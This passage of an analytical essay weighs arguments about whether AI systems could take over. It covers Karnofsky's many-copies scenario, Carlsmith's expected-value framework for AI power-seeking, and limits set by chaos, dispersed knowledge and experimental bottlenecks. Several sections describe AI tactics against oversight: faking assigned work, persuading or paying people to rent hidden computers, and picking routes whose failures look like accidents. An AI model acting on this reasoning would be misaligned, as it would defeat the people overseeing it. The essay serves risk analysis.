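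Like Chollet's similar point about culture, this objection is much weaker against a large number of copies, which have several advantages that don't depend on being cleverer than people:

- Copying: a human expert takes decades to raise and educate, but a developer who has trained one capable AI can run as many copies as the available chips allow.
- Speed: each copy may work many times faster than a person, without sleeping.
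- Shared memory: whatever one copy writes down, the others can read at once, and developers can build what one has learned into all of them.
- Coordination: copies of one system may have the same goals and can predict one another well, so they may need fewer of the contracts and managers that human organisations rely on.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that even people who expect human-level AI soon overlook these collective advantages, which have "nothing to do with raw IQ".

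Training an AI model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky used another researcher's estimates of both amounts to calculate that a company that trained the first human-level AI in about 2036 could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

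The estimate depends on the ratio between the two costs, and a model that reasons at length takes more computing power to run. Still, large teams of AI agents already exist. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI worked about 880,000 hours in total, roughly what 440 people work in a year.

If Karnofsky is right, a takeover would not require premise 2, because enough copies of an AGI could rival a civilisation without any of them being superintelligent. Copying would then matter more to the argument than how intelligent each copy is. Karnofsky's point also partly answers Grace, who thinks AI systems will probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

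A trick that fools one copy of an AI will probably fool the rest, and the copies run on computers whose owners could switch them off. Karnofsky answers that the copies could persuade or pay people to rent other computers for them, or make it look as if they were still doing their assigned work. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that even a harmful technology is hard to turn off once powerful interests depend on it, as with social media platforms. These replies are plausible for an AI that is widely used and trusted, but weaker for one that people already suspect.

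Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems would work together against humans. If they did, a balance of power among the companies that own them would not protect people. But copies with different instructions may pursue different ends, and systems from rival companies have no obvious reason to cooperate. Until the systems escape human control, they also add to their owners' power. Nielsen considers this the more basic problem, because such systems give power to whoever commands them, whether a machine or a person.

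### When an AI would have reason to try

An AI that could take over might still have no reason to attempt it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) begins *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* with the conditions an AI must meet before it makes sense to ask whether it would try. It must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must consider takeover as one of those plans. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to be useful. For example, a takeover that takes a month would not help an AI that wants only to fetch coffee within five minutes.

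For an AI that meets these conditions, Carlsmith lists five factors: how satisfied it would be with its best option short of takeover, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, its chance of success, and how bad failure would be for it. Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs them roughly as an expected value, so the decision can be put as a formula. The AI has reason to try if

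p · S + (1 − p) · F > B

where p is its chance of success, S is the value it places on success after subtracting what it dislikes about the means, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best alternative. It should therefore try only if p is greater than (B − F)/(S − F). The values in the table are invented.

| Case | S | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
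| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Better alternative | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Failure is worse | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Alternative almost worthless | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky assumes that some AI systems could take over very easily, with near-certain success, by a wide variety of methods. When success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and the AI has reason to try if it prefers success even slightly to the alternative. Bostrom imagined an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if taking over the world has almost no downside for the AI. Grace similarly remarks that controlling the universe would help someone find romance, but would take far too much effort to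 be worth considering.

The number of ways to take over matters because developers may manage to give an AI strong inhibitions, for example against lying. If there are thousands of ways, the AI can probably find one that does not count as lying by its own internal standard. If there are only three and all require blatant deception, the inhibition could block them all.

If takeover is difficult, the AI's other preferences matter too. It might want to rule a flourishing country, but not one it could conquer only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. If it needed allies with other goals, it would have to share the results with them. Carlsmith observes that such alliances receive little attention in the classic argument.

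One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* accepted the approach but guessed that an AI would see almost no value in the peaceful alternative, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. The last row of the table shows this case, where a 5 percent chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. But systems that attempted takeover at those odds would usually fail, and people would learn of the danger from some of the failures. An AI that expected its chances to improve would do better to wait, unless it also expected its developers to replace it soon.

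Premise 4, that at least one superintelligence would try to take over, depends partly on premise 3, because the easier takeover is, the less unusual an AI's goals have to be for it to try.

### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Sceptics tend to emphasise how many steps a takeover would require, while defenders of the argument tend to emphasise that there are many ways to carry one out. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has about a 17 percent chance of success (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). If an AI has ten such plans with independent outcomes, the chance that all ten fail is about 16 percent (0.832¹⁰), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84 percent.

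Both calculations are correct, but the conclusion depends on whether the plans are independent. If all ten begin with the same step, such as getting control of computers that the developer cannot see, and that step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, the total chance of success cannot exceed 70 percent, however many plans there are. Failed plans may also reveal what the AI is doing. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of leading people to stop the AI for good, the chance of eventual success drops from 84 to about 29 percent.

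A list of imaginable routes is thus weak evidence by itself that an AI could take control. A single good monitoring system might catch plans as different as stealing money, recruiting supporters and designing a weapon. But an objection to one route doesn't rule out the others, and an AI that planned well would choose routes whose failures looked like accidents.

### Other gaps between ability and control

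Some tasks leave little room to outperform humans. Grace's examples include tic-tac-toe, which no machine can play better than a careful person, and fork design, which is already about as good as it can be. Chaos also limits how well anyone can predict systems such as the weather. But Grace expects more room for improvement in contests, where an AI only has to be better than its opponent. In some fields, an AI slightly better than the best person also surpasses society as a whole, since a problem that no human can solve remains unsolved however many people work on it. The mathematical results of 2026 support this. Building a weapon or an industry is different, because it combines the work of many people.

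The argument also leaves out the AI tools that people will have. Grace argues that because of these tools, independent AI systems may have only a small advantage on large, slow tasks such as major scientific projects, and a bigger one where events move quickly. The tools protect people only if they keep working for their users, which depends partly on whether AI systems would cooperate with one another.

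Intelligence is only one source of power. Others include money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and an AI may start with none of them. Grace knows of no reason to think that a more intelligent party must eventually overtake a less intelligent one that has more of everything else. Compound growth is one possible reason. If an AI began with 1 percent of its rivals' resources, and its resources grew by 50 percent a year while theirs grew by 5 percent, it would catch up in about 13 years. But people would have plenty of time to notice, and the AI would have to be allowed to keep what it earned. Grace notes that the proceeds of an AI's work normally go to its owners.

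Grace's broadest objection is that the argument for takeover would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, do things no individual could, and seek power, but people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. An obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Grace anticipated this reply and answered that the argument must then mention such differences explicitly. On that view, an AI would be more dangerous than a corporation less because of its intelligence than because it could do without human workers, and an AI that still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would share much of a corporation's weakness.

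## Limits on what intelligence can do without experiments and local knowledge

Even an AI that did not need human workers would have to gather information. A plan for controlling society depends on facts such as how people will react, whether a new machine will work the first time, and who in an office can approve a payment. According to several arguments against premise 3, even very good thinking cannot supply such facts on its own.

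### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ, and the error grows about 2.7-fold (the number *e*) in every period of length τ. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after a time

T = τ · ln(Δ/δ)

The length of a reliable forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it only a little. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000), or about 14, of these error-growth times. Adding another 14 would take another million-fold improvement, whether a person or a superintelligence makes the forecast.

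In pinball, for example, suppose each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five. Someone who knows the starting position to within a millimetre will be wrong by 2.5 centimetres after two bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, ten million times more precisely, only delays an error of about that size until the twelfth bounce. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurement, and heat and outside disturbances usually spoil a forecast before that limit matters.

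After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages, such as how often it rains in June. But some chaotic systems shift unpredictably from one pattern to another, which makes even their averages unreliable.

Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how often tiny disturbances in the whole brain lead to different decisions. If they often do, an AI could not predict years ahead what a particular person would do, and would find it hard to control that person over the long term. Most manipulation doesn't require that kind of prediction or control, however. A fraudster who writes to thousands of people, for example, needs only a few of them to answer.

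The main reply is that an agent can steer events without predicting far ahead. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without foreseeing the whole game. In the example above, a player who could see and nudge the ball after every bounce would face only five times the error in their last observation. Farmers likewise irrigate and store grain because they can't forecast next season's rain.

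Steering requires continued access, though. An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Opponents can also make corrections, or choose at random so that nobody can predict their choices. An AI working in secret risks being noticed each time it observes or corrects the system. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that nobody adjusts after it starts, but a much smaller one to an AI that people allow to keep watching and adjusting.

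### Processes without a shortcut

Dean Ball relies on a related idea, computational irreducibility. The scientist Stephen Wolfram uses this term for processes whose outcome can be learned only by going through every step. An astronomer, by contrast, can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working through all the days in between.

Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligent AI has a map of the mountains and must predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will lie in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer faster than nature does, so the AI would have to wait.

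Irreducibility means that nobody can skip steps, but a computer can sometimes carry out the steps faster than nature, as weather simulations do. The example avoids this by asking for an exact answer, which might require following almost every drop of rain and grain of soil, but few plans need that precision. A settler who wants water only needs to know that it collects in the lowest valleys, and a settler with an excavator can choose the river's course. Ball accepts that not every interaction with a complex system is irreducible, so the objection works only if a takeover requires predicting interactions that are irreducible.

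Ball argues more broadly that people improve their understanding mainly by testing ideas, which takes time and money. He doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle, would have invented all of modern science within a few decades. Yudkowsky, the main target of the essay, has claimed that a superintelligence could infer relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. He has also suggested that one might design a genetic sequence that leads, step by step, to molecular machines capable of taking over the world. Ball would support banning AI development if he thought an AI could master such machines overnight.

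The child in ancient Greece shows that intelligence needs knowledge to work with. But an AI built now starts with much of what people have written since Aristotle, so it would have far fewer discoveries to make than the child would. It could also direct many laboratories at once. Ball has promoted automated laboratories that run thousands of experiments in parallel, arguing that AI's predictions are of little use until someone checks them. If a hostile AI gained access to such laboratories, they would weaken the limit his argument depends on.

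### Hayek's knowledge problem

Much useful knowledge is not on the internet. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of the company's knowledge. Other knowledge has never been written down, and no single employee has all of it, because it depends on how thousands of people work together.

Ball is restating an argument about central planning. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. The economist Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information. A committee of experts might collect most scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But an economy also depends on "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which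 machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave these facts out because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions.

People with local knowledge still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they learn it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers around the world use less tin, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

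An AI that tried to run the world's industry by itself would need the knowledge of millions of workers. But prices let buyers benefit from knowledge they lack. A company can buy TSMC's chips without knowing how to make them, and so could an AI with money. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a greater obstacle to an AI that wants to replace people than to one that trades with them while it gains power. It also gives an AI a reason not to harm the people who run the factories until it no longer needs them.

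AI may make this knowledge easier to collect. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's conclusion by turning unwritten knowledge into data that anyone with access can copy, and by letting a head office process far more data than human managers could. For example, recordings of skilled workers can reveal habits the workers could not put into words. Walmart's head office can use sales data to spot surplus stock that once only a local shopkeeper would have noticed.

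Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what the neighbourhood likes. While nobody can transfer that knowledge, it is more efficient for the managers to own the cafés, because they then have more reason to make the effort. Once the head office can own the knowledge as well, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

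λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when the head office directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that value the manager could get without the head office. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less independence, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this.

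In *Would AI-enabled communism work* (Khaleej Times), the economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge. The article also warns that AI is concentrating information in a few very large companies.

The knowledge problem gives more protection when the knowledge is hard to record. Sales records are easy to put in a database, but the working habits of TSMC's engineers may not be. But companies that want AI to do more of their work have a reason to record what their employees know, and the obstacle Ball describes gets smaller as they do.

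### How capable an AI would have to be

Ball writes that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence". The usual answer is that an AI wouldn't need either to take over, because it would only have to beat opponents who also face chaos, slow experiments and missing knowledge. An AI could also use weapons and methods that people already understand, so the case for premise 3 doesn't depend on it deducing relativity from an apple.

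The obstacles Ball lists are unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge, the need for capital, and procedures that involve human oversight. Anyone who plans a coup faces all of these, yet people have seized whole countries. Ball could answer that the world is much harder to seize than one country, and that he relies on the combination of obstacles, not on any one of them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion a judgement about probabilities, much like the calculations with chains of steps and alternative routes in the previous section.

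Critics of Ball also describe a future in which AI runs factories, laboratories, armies and power grids. It would then have the capital, the access and much of the local knowledge that it lacks today. This danger is plausible, but it is a different argument from the one Ball rejects, because people would have given the AI most of its power before it tried to take the rest.

Ball's scepticism is limited to takeover. He expects people to use AI maliciously, with deadly and perhaps catastrophic results.

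### Diminishing returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats such limits as a matter of degree. The essay imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It then asks how much further intelligence would help. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing from another pilot, and Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

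- Speed of the outside world: cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Complexity: nobody can see far ahead in a chaotic system, and an economy may be one.
- Human constraints: laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
- Physical laws: for example, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

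As with partly automated AI research, once the thinking is fast, waiting for experiments takes up most of a project, so more intelligence saves little time.

Amodei thinks researchers could reduce the waiting, perhaps by learning from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals, or by building a larger accelerator. He expects high returns to intelligence in biology, where roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, may account for more than half of all progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck, and because many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

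In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than 100 million geniuses. He said the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but that the real world has many limits. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on other sciences will be smaller than people imagine.

The Marginal Revolution post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress even more than Amodei expects. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives the example of American healthcare. People have had creative ideas for reforming it for decades but have lacked the political will, which more intelligence may not supply.

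Others think Amodei greatly underestimates what lies beyond the "country of geniuses". Human brains run on about 20 watts and did not evolve to do science, yet some people are far better at it than others, which suggests that the returns to intelligence start to diminish only far above the human level. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI would put many times more intellectual work into them than our civilisation has put into any topic.

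Part of this dispute is about whether experiments are necessary in principle. Nobody could work out from the laws of physics alone which molecules are in a human cell, or that dogs exist, so someone has to go and look. But the known laws are short enough to write on a postcard, and a powerful enough mind might use them to calculate some results instead of running experiments. People who expect a great deal from superintelligence mostly accept that it would need some observations, but they expect it to need far fewer experiments than humans do. Amodei expects the remaining experiments to take up most of the time. Neither side can measure how many a superintelligence would need.

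The human constraints on Amodei's list would affect a hostile AI differently from one that respects people, which will wait for a clinical trial and obey a safety law. Amodei told Douthat that an AI that did not have to care about us might go to Mars and build its own factories and society there, and that the speed limit applies to changing our society humanely. His essay is therefore weaker evidence against takeover than against a rapid end to disease. However, governments will try to stop an AI that openly ignores the law.

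### Learning by failing

The essay *Limits to Learning* makes a stricter claim, that data and not thinking sets the main limit on intelligence of any kind. Its evidence comes partly from the scaling laws of language models, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data. A common form is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate. If D is fixed, making the model infinitely large removes only the middle term, and the last one remains. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by generating its own data through self-play, but most real problems have no such source of data.

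The essay also cites European explorers who starved in the Arctic because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build shelters and hunt. The explorers' intelligence did not make up for centuries of local trial and error. An AI trying to take over the world would also have no examples to learn from, because nobody has ever done it. The essay concludes that an AI would almost certainly have to fail conspicuously before it could succeed.

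The scaling law assumes a particular way of training. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, so a better method can get more out of the same data. An AI could also learn the parts of a takeover separately. Records of past coups, frauds and wars are public, and an AI employed to negotiate, run networks and manage projects would practice all three without arousing suspicion. But it could not rehearse the whole plan, and opponents who behaved in new ways would still surprise it.

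### A model of the experimental bottleneck

An experimental bottleneck is a limit on progress set by the time real-world tests take, however good the reasoning behind them. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models this limit mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk compares a superintelligence to Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, detailed records of the planets, and later experiments on light.

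In the model, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction r is productive. (This r has nothing to do with the returns to research in the growth models.) Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of a productive choice is β + (1 − β)r. Every test takes equally long, so a more intelligent agent is faster than a less intelligent one by the factor

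M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

The table compares agents with β = 0.9 and β = 0.1.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive (r) | Chance of a productive choice, β = 0.9 | Chance of a productive choice, β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| close to 0 | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |

Intelligence helps little when half of all ideas work and a lot when nearly all fail, but in this comparison the speed-up is never more than a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

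Luuk also simulated agents working through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. The harder scenarios added 900 worthless hypotheses. A test took one unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical domain. Some versions had ten "chokepoints", steps that take much longer because they require authorisation. The next table gives the average time over 100 runs that each agent needed to make all the progress it could.

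| Scenario | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (perfect choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

Even the agent that always chose the best hypothesis took roughly 95 times as long in the physical domain as in the digital one. In the digital domain, chokepoints slowed the more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) about fivefold and the less intelligent agent (β = 0.1) only 1.6-fold, because the more intelligent agent wasted so little time without them. The more intelligent agent was still faster with chokepoints than the less intelligent agent was without them.

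Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a takeover within days. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses fail, but in physical research, testing hypotheses takes time that no agent can avoid. An agent can therefore be nine times faster than its rivals and still take years.

The same paper expresses an agent's real-world impact as the sum IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but only 0.1 for control scores 0.3. An agent with full control but only 0.1 for intelligence and knowledge scores 1.11. For the second case, Luuk had in mind autocrats of ordinary ability who inherited a powerful state. He describes the formula as an accounting device. The second agent scores higher because Luuk chose to include control as a separate term, so the formula illustrates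 the difference between capability and power but doesn't prove anything about it.

### What the model assumes

The ceiling on the speed-up comes from the way Luuk defines intelligence. Because β cannot exceed 1, no mind can be more than ten times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1. But nobody has measured β for human scientists. If it were 0.001, a mind could be up to 1,000 times as fast as they are. In the simulations, an agent that chose almost entirely at random took 82 times as long in the physical domain as the agent with β = 0.9. We therefore cannot tell from the model how large an AI's advantage over people could be.

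The simulation's gap between the digital and physical domains also comes mostly from an assumption, since Luuk set physical tests to take 100 times as long as digital ones. He says the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

More important, a better mind might need fewer tests. Agents in the model have to confirm each hypothesis before they can test the ones that depend on it, but a real engineer can build on ten untested predictions and test only the finished product. If each prediction independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the product has about a 35 percent chance of working the first time. At 99 percent, that chance rises to about 90 percent, and one test can usually replace ten. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having detonated one of that design before, because its physicists were confident that it would work. They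 did test the more complicated plutonium bomb before using it, and both designs depended on years of smaller experiments.

A better mind might also think of different tests. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. A laboratory that tests the samples one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. If it mixes half of them together, tests the mixture, and keeps halving the group that must contain the bad sample, it needs ten. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would only reduce the number of tests by a constant factor, but in this example the saving grows with the number of samples. With a million samples, the first method takes about 500,000 tests and the second takes 20. Luuk also concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, which the simulation leaves out.

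His reply to the suggestion of running many experiments at once is more convincing. A thousand laboratories can finish a thousand month-long tests in a month, but ten such tests still take ten months if each depends on the result of the one before. An AI can shorten that sequence only by predicting some of the results, which will be hard where its knowledge is poor.

### Which routes to control these limits slow down

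These limits most constrain an AI that needs new physical technology, such as Yudkowsky's molecular machines. It would need materials, equipment and a series of trials, and suppliers or neighbours might notice. In Luuk's field, making a candidate drug can take days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic can take weeks or months, and clinical trials can take years. But much of that time is for making sure that a medicine is safe for patients. Someone developing a weapon could skip those trials, so medicine is a poor guide to how long harmful technology takes to develop.

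These limits are weakest in software. An attacker can see within seconds whether an attack on a program has worked, and one who has a copy of the program can practise without its owner knowing. Luuk accepts this exception and gives the examples of bank transfers made at machine speed and stolen credentials used to reconfigure cloud computers. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval before a critical action. He also admits that companies have commercial reasons to remove such checks. Experiments are needed to find out how well AI systems can break into real networks.

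An AI could test thousands of persuasive messages in an afternoon, but elections are years apart and people can take months to trust an adviser. Fooling one employee also achieves little if no one person in the organisation can approve a dangerous action. AI research is mostly digital, although a shortage of computing power limits its experiments. An AI might therefore improve quickly while its influence over factories and governments grew slowly.

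An AI would not need to make discoveries to use dangerous systems that people have already built, such as missile systems and power grids. Their operators know how to run them, so the AI would mainly need access. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is also weak here, because designers of control rooms deliberately gather the relevant local knowledge in one place.

Where the limits apply, they mostly slow an AI down. If a takeover took ten years instead of ten days, people would have far more chances to discover a hostile AI and shut it down. But they would have less reason to try if it seemed useful and trustworthy, and it could then run many of its experiments openly as part of its work.

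## Intelligence and power among humans

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection and adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

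Legg and Hutter's similar definition partly escapes this objection, because it compares agents that have the same actions available, and few people have had the options Stalin had. But Patel's main point does not depend on the definition. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning.

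In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and accepts that a machine could have whatever skills and drives a politician has. But he claims that developers now make AI more intelligent by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks is only weakly related to power.

### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

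Sweden has unusually good data for testing this claim. For decades its military examined almost every man at about age 18, before he had a career. A written test measured reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and scored them on what researchers call noncognitive ability, which includes traits such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

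Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the cognitive and noncognitive scores of 1.3 million Swedish men to their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) had a higher cognitive score than 83 percent of men and a higher noncognitive score than 92 percent, and was taller than 74 percent. In a formula for predicting who became a chief executive, noncognitive ability had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. An extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Cognitive ability was still more closely related than height to becoming a chief executive, whereas Patel suspects that extreme power may be more closely related to height than to abstract intelligence.

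Cognitive ability made a considerable difference to those chances. Men in the top 12 percent on the written test made up 38 percent of large-company chief executives, while men in the bottom 75 percent made up 31 percent. A man in the top group was nearly eight times as likely to get such a job as a man in the bottom group. Still, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, and almost none of them ran a large company.

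Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same military tests to study politicians in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and male members of parliament scored 0.84 above (one standard deviation is 15 IQ points). Politicians also outscored their siblings. For elected local politicians, the cognitive gap with siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap with the population, so family background explains less than half of the gap with the population. Medical doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the occupations compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but their leadership scores were among the lowest.

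Intelligence is less clearly linked to income. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average cognitive ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as attributing extreme success more to family resources or luck than to ability.

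Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, did not find the same plateau among Finnish men. Their average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale, and scores varied less among high earners. Terviö could not explain why Sweden would differ, but he suggested that the two countries might draw the line between earnings and investment income differently, or that more of Sweden's future high earners might not have tried hard on the test. He and two colleagues later compared over 350,000 men in Finland with as many in Norway. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), describes very similar results in both countries. The top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, and hardly any of them had very low scores.

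The curves in these studies are fairly similar in height but differ in shape near the top. The table puts the Swedish groups on one scale, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Group of Swedish men | Typical cognitive score, in standard deviations above average | Share of men scoring lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of small companies | 0.5 | 69% |
| Mayors | 0.68 | 75% |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | 80% |
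| Chief executives of large companies | 0.95 | 83% |
| Earners above €60,000 a year | 1.0 | 84% |

A typical person in any of these groups is clearly more intelligent than average but would not stand out in a university physics department.

### Why the most powerful are seldom the most intelligent

Patel is right that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but this alone doesn't show that intelligence matters little to power, because we would expect much the same pattern even if it mattered a lot. Suppose that power and intelligence both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which is high for a single psychological trait. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. Their expected intelligence would be half as far above average, which is an IQ of about 136. Around 8,800 people in the same million would have a higher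 IQ than that.

Comparing powerful people with one another makes intelligence look less important still. Adams and colleagues found that cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height had only low correlations with how much chief executives earned or how large their companies were. One reason to expect this is range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. If the correlation in the whole population is ρ, and a selected group has only u times the normal spread of intelligence, the correlation within the group is

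ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.5 and half the normal spread, this comes to 0.28. The formula assumes that employers select on intelligence alone, and the distortion can be worse when they also select on other traits. Suppose people score from 1 to 5 on intelligence and on charm, every combination is equally common, and a job requires a total of at least 8. Those who get the job with an intelligence of 3 all have a charm of 5, while those with an intelligence of 5 have an average charm of 4. Anyone who studied only these people would think that intelligence makes people less charming, though the two traits are unrelated in the population.

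Highly intelligent people may also prefer other work. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues considered this as a reason the cleverest people do not become chief executives. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of the men with better traits than the median large-company chief executive, about 18,000 people, had gone into management. Those in lower-level management jobs outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

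One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The near absence of low scores among top earners in Finland and Norway suggests that this is very unlikely. Adams and colleagues conclude that their three traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top, and the same is probably true of intelligence. This supports Patel's view that authority comes mostly from sources other than intelligence. However, much of what else gets people to the top is noncognitive ability, such as persistence and a steady temper, and there is no obvious reason a machine could not have that too. Luck, family and the number of available jobs account for the rest, and an AI would face some version of each.

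### National test scores

Patel thinks groups are a better guide to AI than individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argued in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average test score matters much more to its prosperity than a person's own score does to their income. By Jones's estimates, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual but about 6 percent higher output per person for a country. A 15-point difference compounds to about 16 percent higher wages for the individual and about 2.4 times the output per person for the country.

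Jones attributes the difference to the benefits intelligent people bring to those around them. He argues that they save more, which provides capital for everyone, and that they cooperate more readily. He reviewed decades of experiments at American universities with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. He found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average admission test score. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build an empire even though some of them gained little.

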